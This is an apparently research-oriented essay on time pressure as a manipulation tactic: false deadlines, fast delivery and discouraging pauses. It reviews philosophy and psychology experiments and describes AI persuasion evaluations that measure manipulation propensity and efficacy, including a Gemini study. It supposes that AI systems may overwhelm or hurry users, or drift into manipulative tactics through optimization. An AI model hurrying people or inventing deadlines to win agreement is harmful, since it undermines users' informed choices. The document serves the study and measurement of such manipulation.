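# Denying People Time to Think: Time Pressure as Manipulation and How AI Evaluations Could Measure It

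## What it means to deny someone time to deliberate

To deliberate is to weigh the reasons for and against a choice before making it. Deliberation includes checking facts and asking other people, and it takes time. Someone who wants another person's agreement can offer better reasons, or can leave that person too little time to examine the reasons given. Time pressure is anything that leaves a person less time to deliberate than they would otherwise take. Salespeople and fraudsters use it, and philosophers disagree about when it amounts to manipulation.

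In an invented example, Ruth owns a house with an eighteen-year-old boiler, and a salesman visits to offer her a new one for £3,200. He plans to tell her that boilers of that age tend to fail in winter, that the new one would cut her gas use by about a fifth, and that it comes with a ten-year guarantee. He makes the first argument and stops while she thinks about it. When he gets to the gas saving, she fetches last year's bill and they work out the sum together. She would like her brother, a plumber, to look at the quotation, so the salesman leaves it on the table and asks her to ring next week.

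Now suppose the salesman makes the same three arguments in the same words, but without pausing. He has moved on to the guarantee before Ruth finds the bill. He says the price goes up tonight. The order form on his tablet locks ten minutes after he opens it, and he cannot open another. When Ruth mentions her brother, he replies that relatives always find a reason to put things off. He tells her she is perfectly able to decide for herself, and she signs.

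The salesman denied Ruth time in four ways. He *claimed a deadline* when he said that the price would go up that night. A claimed deadline is a statement, true or false, that someone has to decide soon. He *imposed a time limit* with the locking form, which set a real cut-off after which she could no longer choose. He raised his *throughput*, the amount of material he delivered per minute, beyond what she could weigh. And he *opposed a pause*, which means discouraging someone from waiting, consulting another person or leaving the conversation.

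These work by different means. The time limit applies whether or not Ruth believes in it, while the claimed deadline reduces her time only if she takes it seriously. High throughput can reduce the time she has to think about each argument, even to nothing, without shortening the visit. Opposing a pause makes it awkward for Ruth to use the time she has, because she must overrule the salesman to do so. An experimenter who varies only one of the four therefore learns little about the other three.

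### Claimed deadlines and honest warnings

The claimed deadline is the hardest to classify, because it is also a reason to buy. If the price really does go up tonight, waiting will cost Ruth money, and a careful buyer would want to know that. The deadline is therefore part of the salesman's case, like the guarantee, and the second visit contained one more argument than the first. If more people sign after visits of the second kind, some of them may be responding sensibly to a price rise, and a count of signatures cannot separate them from the people who signed because they felt hurried. Throughput is easier to separate from content, because the salesman can talk faster without adding a claim.

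A warning about a deadline can also be true and urgent without being manipulative. In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives the examples of a passenger who warns a driver of an imminent crash and someone who reminds a friend that a bill is due. Other examples are a surgeon who tells a family that an operation cannot wait until morning, and a lawyer who tells a client that the court will reject an appeal filed after Friday. The illness or the court's calendar limits the time, and the speaker only reports the limit, which helps the listener use the available time well. Without the lawyer's warning, the client would take too long to decide and lose the appeal. The lawyer also has no reason to mind if the client calls the court to check the date. Sunstein writes that the mark of manipulation is often a "justified sense of ex post betrayal". Ruth would feel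 this if she found out that the price had not moved all year, but the client would not, because the court's deadline was real.

False urgency is common enough in online shops to have its own entry in catalogues of manipulative design. Deceptive Patterns' *Fake urgency* page describes Hurrify, an app that let shops on the sales platform Shopify display a countdown to the end of a sale. By default, the countdown restarted when it reached zero, so a shopper who ignored it lost nothing. According to the page, such timers work because shoppers have less time to evaluate the information and may feel anxious or stressed. These effects are separate, since a shopper with plenty of time left could still feel anxious.

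Some deadlines fall between the honest warning and the fake timer because the seller makes them true. Suppose the boiler firm really does raise its price every evening, solely to hurry customers. Everything the salesman says is then accurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised by the philosopher Robert Noggle in March 2026) discusses such cases as the manipulation of situations rather than persons. The political scientist William Riker called the political version of this "structuring the world so you can win". Other writers, including the philosopher Claudia Mills, prefer to reserve the word "manipulation" for attempts to change how a person sees the options. Even in that narrower sense, true statements can be manipulative because, as Sunstein points out, a seller can make a real feature look far more important than it is. A salesman does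 this when he brings up a genuine £40 price rise six times in ten minutes.

### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines rational persuasion as trying to influence someone by offering reasons that the person can think about and evaluate. It defines coercion as constraining someone's options until the only rational course is the one the coercer wants. Evaluating a reason takes time, so giving Ruth a reason she has no chance to evaluate does not meet the definition of rational persuasion, however good the reason may be. The second visit is therefore doubtful at best as rational persuasion, even if every statement in it was true.

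It was not coercion either, since Ruth could have sent the salesman away and kept her old boiler. *Online Manipulation* (2019), a longer article by the same three authors, observes that an option may be acceptable to one person but not another. For example, the threat of dismissal is easier to resist for someone with other job prospects. If Ruth's boiler had failed in January and no other firm could come for a fortnight, a ten-minute limit would have been much closer to a threat.

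Whether the second visit was manipulation depends on what manipulation is. Noggle sorts most proposed definitions into three families: influence that bypasses reason, trickery, and pressure.

Taken literally, bypassing reason means producing behaviour without any input from deliberation, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. Neither a false deadline nor fast talk does this. Ruth was thinking throughout, although the price rise she was thinking about may not have existed and she had not examined half the arguments. Noggle objects that the literal reading is so strict that it would exclude ordinary guilt trips and nagging, and most defenders of the idea have adopted a looser reading.

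A looser version defines manipulation as hidden influence. For Susser and colleagues, a manipulator intentionally exploits weaknesses in someone's decision-making in a way that the person is unaware of and could not easily become aware of. A false deadline counts, because they treat deception as a special case of manipulation. Speed alone seems not to count, since Ruth can hear how fast the man is talking. *Online Manipulation* describes friends who openly parade martinis in front of someone who ought not to drink. Susser and colleagues argue that this is not manipulation, because he knows what is going on and can weigh it like any other influence.

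But that defence works only if he has time to do the weighing, and speed takes that time away. Ruth can see that the salesman is going fast, but she may not notice the effect on her, because noticing it would take the spare attention that the salesman is using up. So there is a good case for counting deliberate speed as hidden influence after all, though this stretches the ordinary sense of "hidden".

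Sunstein's own definition covers speed more directly. He proposes that influence is manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage or appeal to people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. Both the false deadline and the rapid delivery can fail that standard, and "sufficiently" lets it vary with the decision, since buying a pencil requires less reflection than buying a boiler. But the definition is too broad. Noggle notes that graphic warnings about smoking, or dressing up for an interview, influence people by non-rational means without seeming manipulative. Every conversation also has some pace, so a naturally quick talker would count as slightly manipulative. In *Defining Manipulation* (2025), Sunstein instead describes manipulation as influence that does not *respect* the capacity for reflective choice. This wording separates the boiler salesman from a quick talker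 who slows down on request, because only the quick talker shows respect for that capacity.

The false deadline is most clearly manipulative on trickery accounts. On these accounts, a manipulator induces a faulty belief, emotion or pattern of attention, and "the price goes up tonight" is a faulty belief if the price won't change. Presenting sound arguments quickly involves no trick. Speed becomes a trick when the speaker uses it to keep the listener from noticing that an argument is weak, which matches Mills's description of bad reasons disguised as good ones, or when the hurry causes more alarm than the stakes warrant.

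Pressure accounts define manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. In a standard example from the medical ethicists Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, a patient remains unconvinced by the case for a drug but takes it because refusing would upset the doctor. Opposing a pause applies the same kind of pressure. A false deadline also counts because it penalizes waiting, and so does a real deadline that a firm created to hurry people. Speed counts only to the extent that interrupting is awkward. This kind of pressure is usually obvious, and Noggle uses nagging and peer pressure as counterexamples to the view that manipulation is hidden influence.

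Noggle himself proposes to unite trickery and pressure as ways of inducing mistakes. Pressure does so by getting people to act against their better judgement, as Ruth does if she thinks she ought to ring her brother but signs anyway. Noggle acknowledges in his entry that this explanation of pressure may not convince everyone.

So the looser bypassing views, the trickery accounts and the pressure accounts all condemn the false deadline, but they disagree about whether to condemn speed. An evaluator who searches conversations for false statements will catch the false deadline and miss the speed. The ethicist Anne Barnhill, whom Noggle cites, suggests that for many purposes agreeing on a definition matters less than identifying the specific feature that prompted the charge of manipulation and asking whether that kind of influence is a problem. Here that feature is the lost chance to deliberate,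 and researchers can measure it and its consequences without an agreed definition of manipulation.

### How people rate the nearest tactics

Lists of influence techniques tend to put time pressure under another heading or leave it out. *Social Influence across conversational contexts* (Muir, Dewdney and colleagues, 2025) compiles a taxonomy of 42 techniques that people use in conversation, drawn from 34 articles. None of them is time pressure itself, and none covers rapid delivery, deadlines, or steering someone away from outside advice. The closest is "remind of scarcity", which derives from the psychologist Robert Cialdini's principle that people respond to offers that are scarce and time-limited. "Persistence", meaning repeated asking, somewhat resembles opposing someone's wish to pause.

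The researchers asked 164 people in the UK to imagine someone trying to talk them into an action they might be reluctant to take, such as handing over money. The participants then rated 40 of the techniques on scales from 1 to 7. Their mean ratings for the two relevant techniques appear here beside the two ends of the list:

| Technique | Persuasion (1), manipulation (4), coercion (7) | Harmful | Would succeed on me | Speaker's intentions hidden |
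|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present logical reasons | 1.92 | 2.27 | 4.17 | 3.54 |
| Remind of scarcity | 3.29 | 2.82 | 2.92 | 3.19 |
| Persistence | 4.17 | 4.02 | 2.89 | 2.34 |
| Threats | 6.60 | 6.17 | 2.70 | 1.71 |

Statistical clustering sorted the ratings into two groups, one persuasive and one manipulative or coercive. Scarcity fell mostly in the persuasive group, by 106 ratings to 48, and persistence mostly in the other, by 106 to 49. People therefore seem fairly relaxed about appeals to scarcity. But *reminding* someone of scarcity implies that it is real, so the mild rating may not apply to a shortage or deadline that the speaker made up.

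The ratings also count against the idea that manipulation is hidden. Participants found the intentions behind the manipulative and coercive techniques more obvious than those behind the persuasive ones, such as humour or friendliness, which fits the pressure account better. This does not quite refute Susser and colleagues, since a person can see that a salesman wants a signature without seeing how his pace helps him get it.

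I would put the least weight on the column about success. Most participants thought neither scarcity nor persistence would affect them much, but Muir and colleagues contrast such answers with how well influence techniques work in real scams. The participants were judging written descriptions, with nobody waiting for a reply.

### Fast and slow thinking, and tests of AI systems

Dual-process theories in psychology are usually used to explain why lost time should matter. They divide thinking into fast, automatic processes, which people mostly can't observe in themselves, and slower, effortful reasoning of the kind Ruth used on her gas bill. If this division is right, a person in a hurry will leave more of the decision to the fast processes. The decision won't necessarily be worse, because quick judgements are often correct, and Ruth might have bought the same boiler after a week's thought.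 The theory predicts how people decide under time pressure, but experiments have to show the size and direction of the effect.

The relevant experiments on AI systems are persuasion evaluations, in which people talk with a model and researchers measure what changes. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) reports one that Google DeepMind ran on Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Participants first rated their view on a question about public policy, finance or health from 0 to 100. Some then exchanged at least five rounds of messages with the model, which had instructions to favour one side, while others turned over information cards that also leaned one way. Afterwards, everyone rated their view again and faced choices that tested whether they would act on it, including one that involved money.

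Such a study measures two things. *Propensity* is how often a model uses a manipulative tactic. *Efficacy* is how much people's beliefs or actions change after the interaction, compared here with the people who read the cards. Akbulut and colleagues found that propensity did not consistently predict efficacy, so one measurement cannot replace the other. A model might claim a deadline in every conversation without changing anyone's beliefs or actions. Efficacy also includes the effect of honest argument, which is why the researchers call it "persuasive" rather than "manipulative" efficacy.

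Several definitions of manipulation require intent, but both measurements can be made without deciding whether a model intends anything. Noggle's entry considers an algorithm that tries different ways of influencing users and keeps whatever works. It could arrive at tactics that people would call manipulative in a human, even though nobody planned them. In response to such cases, the philosopher Michael Klenk defines manipulation as influence exerted without concern for whether it reveals reasons to the person. Throughput fits this definition well. A chatbot can produce a page of argument in seconds without planning to overwhelm the reader, but the reader has just as much to read as if it had.

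Throughput also exposes a limit of propensity as a measure. An evaluator can count the claimed deadlines in a transcript, but without timestamps cannot tell whether each reply took two seconds to arrive or forty.

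## Persuasion experiments that limited the chance to object

Psychologists studied throughput long before chatbots existed, mostly by speeding up recorded speech or making it hard for people to concentrate on a message. They interfered with people's thinking to learn how people think about persuasive messages. Unlike Ruth's two visits, their experiments kept the words the same and varied the chance to think about them.

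### Why hurry should help weak arguments

Most of these studies rely on the *elaboration likelihood model*, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out at length in 1986. Elaboration means thinking carefully about the content of a message. How much people do this depends on their motivation, or how much they want to think about the message, and their ability, which covers whatever makes the thinking possible, such as knowledge, quiet and time. Ruth had plenty of motivation because £3,200 was at stake, but the salesman's speed reduced her ability.

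People with enough of both take what the theory calls the central route to a new attitude. They examine the arguments, and the thoughts they have in response determine whether they end up for or against the proposal. People who lack either one take the peripheral route, relying on things that are easy to judge, such as whether the speaker is likeable. A person can also be anywhere between these two extremes.

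*Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken, 1980) reports an experiment on how motivation affects persuasion. People read a message by a likeable or unlikeable writer that contained either two or six arguments. Those who expected to discuss the topic at a later session changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, and the writer's likeability made no difference. Those who expected to discuss a different topic were influenced by the writer's likeability but not by the number of arguments.

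Central-route processing includes *counterarguing*, or thinking of objections to a message while receiving it. This takes time, so a listener who is still forming an objection when the next argument begins has to abandon the objection or miss the argument.

If hurry works by cutting counterarguing short, its effect should depend on the arguments. A weak argument provokes objections, so it does better when the listener has no time for them. A strong argument mostly provokes supporting thoughts, and hurry cuts those short too. Here are some invented figures for average agreement with a proposal, out of 100:

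| | Enough time to think | Too little time |
|---|---|---|
| Strong arguments | 70 | 58 |
| Weak arguments | 35 | 47 |

Hurry raises agreement with the weak case by 12 points and lowers agreement with the strong case by the same amount. The gap between the rows measures *discernment*, or how much more sound arguments move people than weak ones do, and it falls from 35 points to 11. Average agreement is 52.5 in both columns, so an experimenter who ignored argument quality would conclude that hurry had no effect.

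Experimenters in this research test arguments beforehand and call them "strong" if people who think about them carefully respond with mostly favourable thoughts. A well-made false argument can therefore count as strong.

### Distraction

Petty, Gary Wells and Timothy Brock published the classic test in 1976. They gave listeners a second task during a persuasive message. As the theory predicts, the distraction increased agreement when the message was easy to argue against and reduced it when the message was hard to argue against.

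Albarracin and Wyer (2001), in *Elaborative and Nonelaborative Processing of a Behavior-Related Communication*, examined more closely what distracted people fail to do. They gave 83 psychology students a newsletter in favor of introducing comprehensive exams at their university. One strong version said graduates would get higher starting salaries, while a weak one said the exams would improve performance by making students more anxious. All the students had five minutes and were told to read the text only once. Half of them read it while a loud recording played of two students getting to know each other.

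Among undistracted readers, the strong arguments produced attitudes 2.61 points more favourable than the weak ones, on a scale from −5 to +5. Among distracted readers, the difference was only 0.62. In a straw vote by the same students, strong arguments raised support by 51 percentage points without distraction and by 38 with it, a difference that could be due to chance in a sample of this size.

The distracted students had taken in the newsletter's claims, since strong arguments affected their beliefs about the exams' consequences as much as other readers' beliefs. But the distracted students made less use of those beliefs to form an overall attitude, and the distraction also interfered with how they judged drawbacks the newsletter had left out, such as the extra work. Their attitudes instead followed their mood, which Albarracin and Wyer had manipulated by having the students write about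 a happy or an infuriating experience and then serving them Coke or bitter tonic water.

A person can understand and believe each claim in a pitch without working out whether the claims together give them a good reason to accept it. Ruth might know that the new boiler would cut her gas use by a fifth but not have compared the saving with the price.

In a later experiment with about twice as many participants, Albarracin and Wyer gave people more time to think about the implications of the message. Distraction then made no difference to how much argument strength affected attitudes. The effect was 1.10 points for distracted readers and 1.05 for the others, compared with 0.62 and 2.61 in the first experiment. Most of the convergence therefore came from a smaller effect among undistracted readers, whom extra time should not have made less responsive to argument strength. The comparison is rough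 because the two experiments had different participants, but it weakens the result as evidence that a pause helps.

Distraction also takes away attention rather than time, since all the readers in the first experiment had the same five minutes. Fast speech is closer to what the salesman did.

### Fast speech

Advertisers have a reason to care about speed, because shorter advertisements cost less to broadcast. In *Time compression, response opportunity, and persuasion*, Moore, Hausknecht and Thamodaran (1986) ran a series of experiments on recorded advertisements that they had sped up. People had fewer thoughts about the claims in the faster versions, and their opinion of the brand depended less on the quality of the message and more on the credibility of the source. Speed made strong arguments less persuasive and weak ones more persuasive, which is the crossing pattern in the invented table.

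Hausknecht and Moore (1986), in *The Effects of Time Compressed Advertising on Brand Attitude Judgments*, repeated an earlier compression study after correcting possible flaws in its design. They again found that compression interfered with people's processing of the message, but they did not find that it made people pay more attention to other cues, so that part of the earlier result is less certain. Hurry may weaken the influence of good reasons without strengthening the influence of anything else in particular.

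Stephen Smith and David Shaffer also tested this idea in 1991, soon after the United States had raised its legal drinking age to 21. According to *How To Speak Persuasively* (2011), a short popular account of the study, they tried to convince one group of students that the age should stay at 21 and another that it should not. Students mostly dislike the limit. The message they disagreed with was most persuasive when spoken fast and least persuasive when spoken slowly, and the reverse was true for the message they agreed with. The explanation is that fast speech leaves students less time to think of objections when they disagree, and less time to think of further supporting reasons when they agree.

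In a follow-up, *Speed of Speech and Persuasion*, Smith and Shaffer (1995) compared messages at 180 and 220 words per minute and varied the strength of the arguments and the topic's relevance to the listener. The faster speech made listeners worse at telling strong arguments from weak ones, both when the topic was moderately relevant to them and when it was highly relevant.

Guyer, Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues ran the largest and most careful test in *Vocal Speed and Processing of Persuasive Messages* (2024). They suspected that older studies disagreed because most had compared only two speeds. They recorded a woman describing a scheme under which students would work part-time for their university in return for lower fees, and changed the speed digitally without altering her pitch. In the strong version of the message, the scheme led to smaller classes and student groups supported it.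 In the weak version, it took up much of students' leisure time and only the administration supported it.

Their first experiment assigned 332 Canadian undergraduates to one of four speeds. The second column of this table shows how much of the variation in attitudes the quality of the arguments accounted for (partial eta squared, where 0 means none and 1 means all of what other factors leave unexplained):

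| Words per minute | Effect of argument quality | Listed thoughts relevant to the message | Speaker's apparent confidence (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 | 0.03 | 56.4% | 2.95 |
| 148 | 0.15 | 76.4% | 4.70 |
| 192 | 0.10 | 81.4% | 5.89 |
| 197 | 0.06 | 75.0% | 5.39 |

Discernment was lowest at the slowest speed. Guyer and colleagues suggest that very slow speech bores and tires people, so more time per argument does not necessarily mean more thought about it. The exact figures for the fastest speeds are somewhat suspect, because the speaker's apparent confidence drops by half a point between two recordings that differ by only five words per minute, which few listeners would notice.

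The second experiment, with 307 students at a Spanish university, tested speeds of 113, 174 and 202 words per minute. Discernment was about the same at the two lower speeds and fell at the highest. The researchers had registered a prediction of a straight-line effect in advance and adopted the curve after analysing all their data together.

In that pooled analysis of six experiments and up to 3,958 people, discernment was highest at moderate speeds (p = 0.031 for the curved effect), and speed had no significant linear effect. The curved effect is small. Strong arguments outscored weak ones by about one point on a seven-point scale, and the coefficients imply that speeding up a normal voice by 25% would narrow this gap by very roughly a quarter of a point. In the two main experiments, strong arguments kept an advantage at every speed. Fast talk at the speeds people actually use therefore seems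 to weaken listeners' judgement somewhat, but not eliminate it.

### Do fast speakers just seem more competent?

A simpler explanation for the success of fast talkers is that they sound as if they know what they are talking about. In 1976 Norman Miller and colleagues tried to convince people that caffeine was bad for them, in what PsyBlog's *Speaking Faster Can Make You More Persuasive* describes as one of the first experiments on speech rate. Faster speech made the speaker more credible and more persuasive. However, Miller's speakers changed their own pace, and Guyer and colleagues point out that people who try to talk faster may also change their volume and pitch.

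If speed worked only through apparent competence, it would help every message about equally. In the invented example, it might add 8 points to both figures in the left-hand column, giving 78 and 43, and discernment would stay at 35. An experimenter can therefore tell the explanations apart by varying argument quality along with speed. Both explanations can also be true. Adding 8 points to the right-hand column gives 66 and 55, so hurry would lower the strong case's figure by 4 points and raise the weak one's by 20.

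Both seem to be true. The speaker's apparent competence best explains cases where fast speech raises agreement overall. Smith and Shaffer found such a rise only among listeners for whom the topic was moderately relevant, and the speaker's perceived credibility accounted for it. In *Speech Rate, Intonation, and Pitch* (2019), an earlier paper from members of Guyer's team, fast speech made speakers seem more confident in an experiment with 394 people. Listeners who were thinking little took that confidence as a direct reason to agree, while in those who were thinking hard, it led to more favourable thoughts about the message. So fast speech can persuade someone who has had every chance to deliberate, and a rise in agreement alone does not show that a fast speaker denied anyone time to think.

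Perceived competence explains the loss of discernment much less well. It also doesn't easily explain the drinking-age result, since a speaker who seems competent should be more persuasive to both audiences. Guyer and colleagues tested the two explanations by asking listeners how confident the speaker seemed and how well they had been able to follow her. In the pooled data, strong arguments beat weak ones by 1.15 points among listeners who felt well able to follow and by 0.80 points among those who did not. The curved effect of speed on discernment disappeared when the researchers controlled for how well listeners felt able to follow, but remained when they controlled for the speaker's apparent confidence.

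The weakness of this test is that the experimenters didn't manipulate how well people felt they could follow the argument. Someone who has just noticed that an argument is bad may well report having followed it better.

Hurry may also do less to prevent objections from forming than the theory implies. Guyer and colleagues asked the Canadian students to list up to ten thoughts they had had while listening and to mark each as positive or negative. If speed suppresses objections, the weak message should have drawn fewer negative thoughts when it was fast, but the researchers found no such change. Instead, the students' attitudes matched their listed thoughts least closely at the slowest and fastest speeds. The students wrote their lists after the recording ended, so they may have come up with some of the objections then. But the finding fits well with Albarracin and Wyer's distracted readers,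 who held relevant beliefs but failed to use them. Perhaps people in a hurry have doubts but don't act on them.

### When speed backfires

Speaking fast can hurt a persuader who has a good case. Speed reduced persuasion in the compressed advertisements when the arguments were strong, and in the drinking-age study when the audience already agreed. Older studies that Guyer and colleagues review also found that listeners sometimes considered fast talkers condescending, or less polite, kind and dependable.

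Guyer and colleagues suggest a tactic that they think researchers should test. A debater could present strong arguments at a moderate pace and then hurry through the opponent's. The debater's average speed would not reveal the change of pace.

### From recordings to conversations

These experiments use recordings or fixed texts, which gives them strong control over content but prevents participants from asking questions, requesting a slower pace or calling someone who knows the subject. The effects could be larger than in conversation because participants cannot defend themselves by interrupting, or smaller because participants who don't have to reply can give the message their full attention. The experiments also cover only throughput and distraction, not claimed deadlines or speakers who oppose a pause.

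Most participants were students giving opinions on university policy minutes after hearing about it, with no money at stake. Guyer and colleagues left it unclear whether the fee scheme would apply at the listeners' own university, because the theory predicts that speed matters most when people are moderately involved. Their estimate therefore comes from conditions that favour finding an effect.

Phone calls inviting people to take part in a survey provide some evidence from outside the laboratory. Christie Nicholson, reporting in *Scientific American* on research by José Benki and colleagues, writes that callers got the best results at about three and a half words per second (210 per minute) and did worse if they spoke much slower or faster. That is slightly above the speed at which the Spanish students became less discerning. The best pace for getting people to agree may be a little too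 fast for careful thought, although agreeing to a survey requires hardly any. Callers who paused often also did better than perfectly fluent ones. Callers who speak at different speeds may differ in other ways, such as experience.

### Synthetic voices

Synthetic voices should make such research easier, since software can change their tempo without changing anything else, but the largest recent experiments have varied other features. Jia, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Voice Assortment Problem*, randomized 123,946 outbound calls by a chatbot and compared phrasings, emotional tones, and the apparent age and gender of the voice. They found no voice that worked best everywhere. In *The Sound of Persuasion*, 4,300 people discussed politics by phone with AI agents that shared one prompt and had either a male or a female voice.

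In *Exploring the Impact of Modality and Speech Rate Manipulation*, Leschanowsky, Sergeeva and colleagues (2025) varied tempo, but only for one word. They had 594 people in the UK listen to a synthetic voice asking for permission to collect personal data for an imaginary fitness app. The request ended with "Please choose Decline or Accept", and some listeners heard one of those two words spoken 20% faster. The researchers expected the faster word to stand out less, so that people would choose the other.

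Over the whole sample, speeding up either "Accept" or "Decline" shifted people towards accepting, though one of these changes should have put them off. For a moderately intrusive request, 39.7% accepted at normal speed, 44.3% when "Decline" was fast and 55.8% when "Accept" was fast, but the differences were not statistically significant at any single level of intrusiveness. The experiment tests emphasis more than time pressure, because speeding up one word saves a fraction of a second and the listeners then chose by pressing a button in their own time.

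In an earlier study in the same paper, Leschanowsky and colleagues presented permission requests to 343 people as either text or synthetic speech. Those who heard the request were less willing to accept it, even though they could replay it as often as they liked. The researchers suspect that spoken requests are harder to process. If so, making a message harder to follow does not always increase agreement, and may reduce it when refusing is the safe choice.

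## Reasoning experiments with deadlines

A persuasion experiment can show that hurry changes people's opinions, but an opinion about a campus job scheme is not right or wrong. Psychologists who study reasoning use logic puzzles and news headlines, which have correct answers, so they can count the mistakes that hurry causes. They usually limit the time people have to answer after reading, rather than speeding up the message.

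### How researchers restrict deliberation

The most direct method is to impose a time limit. In 2005 the psychologists Jonathan Evans and Jodie Curtis-Holmes used one to study *belief bias*, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable. An example is the argument "All flowers need water, roses need water, therefore roses are flowers." The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, since the same reasoning would prove that cats are flowers. They had people judge arguments of this type either at their own pace or within ten seconds. The people with ten seconds showed substantially more belief bias and gave fewer logically correct answers.

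Choosing a time limit is hard because people need several seconds just to read the problem. *Fast logic?* (Bago and De Neys, 2017) based its limit on a test in which 52 people read the problems and clicked on any answer without trying to solve them. They took just under three seconds on average, so participants in the main study got three seconds. Earlier researchers used wordier problems and had to allow twelve seconds, which leaves ample time for reasoning. Even three seconds is only a practical choice, because no theory specifies how fast an answer must be to count as intuitive.

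Instead of setting a deadline, researchers can give people something else to hold in mind, which they call a *cognitive load*. Bago and De Neys showed participants four dots in a three-by-three grid for two seconds before a reasoning problem. After answering the problem, participants had to pick out the dot pattern from four options. Remembering the dots uses working memory, which people need to keep track of a chain of reasoning. The task resembles the recorded chatter that distracted Albarracin and Wyer's readers.

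The easiest method is to ask people for the first answer that comes to mind, but then the researcher can't tell who followed the instruction. Many experiments combine two or three of these methods.

### Answering the same problem twice

The ten-second experiment seemed to confirm a popular version of dual-process theory, defended by Evans and Stanovich (2013), in which fast processes supply a default answer that stands unless slower reasoning intervenes. In the belief-bias task, the default would be to accept whatever sounds true, and a hurried person would have no time to correct it.

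But comparing a hurried group with an unhurried one doesn't show that anyone corrected a first answer, because the people who had plenty of time may have reasoned properly from the start. To find out, researchers need to know each person's first answer, so the psychologist Valerie Thompson and others developed the *two-response method*. Participants answer a problem at once, then see it again and answer with as much time as they like.

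In the deadline version of one of Bago and De Neys's problems, a participant reads that a study contained engineers and professional boxers. Two seconds later, she learns that one person from the study is strong. After another two seconds, she sees that there were 995 engineers and 5 boxers, and is asked which group the person more likely belongs to. She has three seconds to answer, and the screen turns yellow after two. Strength makes her think of boxers, so she clicks "boxer" and rates her confidence from 0 to 100.

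She then sees the problem again without a time limit and considers the numbers. Suppose that 90% of the boxers are strong and only 20% of the engineers are. That makes 4.5 strong boxers and 199 strong engineers, so a strong person is about 44 times as likely to be an engineer as a boxer. "Boxer" would be the better answer only if strength were more than 199 times as common among boxers as among engineers. She changes her answer to "engineer".

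According to the theory, this is how people normally reach the right answer when a stereotype points to the wrong one. Bago and De Neys ran four experiments with different combinations of deadline, load and instructions, using problems like this one and logic puzzles in which believability conflicted with validity. They sorted the results by whether each answer was right:

| First answer, then final answer | Group problems | Logic puzzles |
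|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then wrong | 56.7% | 48.1% |
| Right, then right | 30.0% | 42.3% |
| Wrong, then right | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| Right, then wrong | 3.2% | 3.6% |

Participants rarely started with a wrong answer and then corrected it. Of the correct final answers, 74.8% on the group problems and 87.6% on the logic puzzles were the same as the participant's first answer. Unlimited time raised accuracy from about 33% to 40% on the group problems, and from about 46% to 48% on the logic puzzles.

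Lucky guesses don't explain the correct first answers. When Bago and De Neys reversed the numbers so that the stereotype pointed to the right group, people were right both times in about 90% of cases, a rate they could not have reached by guessing. Adding a deadline or a cognitive load also didn't make people less likely to be right both times.

These results suggest that hurrying does little harm to people's reasoning, but the experiment probably understates the harm. Participants earned between 30 and 50 cents for about twenty minutes, so they had little reason to use the extra time, and they may have been reluctant to change an answer they had already given. Those who did change their answer had been less confident at first and took longer over the second one. The method measures the effect of an *opportunity* to deliberate, and someone about to spend £3,200 has more reason to use that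 opportunity than these participants did.

Later work also makes the belief-bias result look less general. Schubert, Ferreira and colleagues (2021) cite one experiment in which showing problems on screen for less time did not increase belief bias, and another in which people with more time gave more belief-based answers. Thompson (2018) describes work in which people gave answers consistent with logic and probability even under a very tight deadline.

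The difficulty of the problem may account for some of the disagreement. In *When fast logic meets slow belief*, people judged either whether a conclusion was believable or whether it was valid. On moderately complex problems, validity and believability interfered equally with judgements of each other. On the most complex problems, believability interfered more. Simple logic may therefore come to mind as quickly as belief does. If so, time pressure should impair reasoning mainly on hard problems.

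In *Advancing theorizing about fast and slow thinking*, De Neys (2023) argues more broadly that there is no sound basis for assigning some answers only to intuition and others only to deliberation. Feiman (2023) agrees but sees a deeper problem. In *Conflict Paradigms Cannot Reveal Competence*, he argues that tasks measuring how one mental process interferes with another reveal little about how the disrupted process works on its own.

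So a deadline can change people's answers without showing which kind of thinking produced them. For someone facing a salesman, it matters more whether a quick answer is likely to be good. Bago and De Neys propose that performance depends on the relative strength of competing intuitions. If so, Ruth's brother, the plumber, might see at a glance that £3,200 was too much, and a ten-minute limit would make little difference to him. Ruth needs the time because she has no such intuition about boilers.

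### Believing false statements

People solving logic puzzles are supposed to assume the premises are true, but a salesman's premises may be false. *Unbelieving the Unbelievable* (Gilbert, Krull and Malone, 1990) describes a study, presented as research on language learning, in which people saw statements and learned whether each was true or false. Interrupting them made them more likely to mistake false statements for true ones, but not true statements for false ones. Gilbert and colleagues explained this with the philosopher Spinoza's idea that understanding a statement includes accepting it. On this view, rejecting it is an extra step that an interruption can prevent. Descartes held the more intuitive view that people can understand a claim first and decide afterwards whether to believe it.

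Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993), in *You can't not believe everything you read*, tested whether such mistakes affect decisions. Participants read crime reports in which some statements were labeled false, then recommended a prison sentence. Some also had to watch for the number 5 among digits crawling past. They recommended sentences nearly twice as long when the false statements made the crime sound worse as when they made it sound more excusable. Participants without the extra task recommended 7.03 years when the false statements made the crime sound worse and 6.03 years when they made it sound more excusable. A third experiment used time pressure instead of an extra task, with false information about a college student, and participants again believed information they should have rejected.

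These participants did not have to work out which statements were false, because the statements were labeled. Hasson (2005), which questions the Spinozan account, describes Gilbert's participants as misremembering false information as true. Hurry may only have kept them from connecting each label with its statement. A buyer gets no labels, so an experiment in which people have to detect falsehoods themselves is closer to her situation.

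*Fake news, fast and slow* (Bago, Rand and Pennycook, 2020) reports such an experiment with real headlines from social media. Each participant saw 16 headlines, half of them true, and answered yes or no to whether each one accurately described something that had happened. Half of the headlines favoured Republicans and half favoured Democrats. About 600 people used the two-response method. They gave their first answer within seven seconds, the average time needed to read a headline, while remembering a pattern of five dots. They then gave their final answer with no deadline and no pattern to remember. About 400 others answered only once, at their own pace.

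After thinking, people were less likely to accept false headlines, but their acceptance of true ones hardly changed. The coefficients imply that the odds of accepting a false headline fell by roughly a third, so someone who had accepted 40% of them would then accept about 31%. In a pre-test with 623 people and politically neutral headlines, deliberation also made people better at telling true headlines from false ones.

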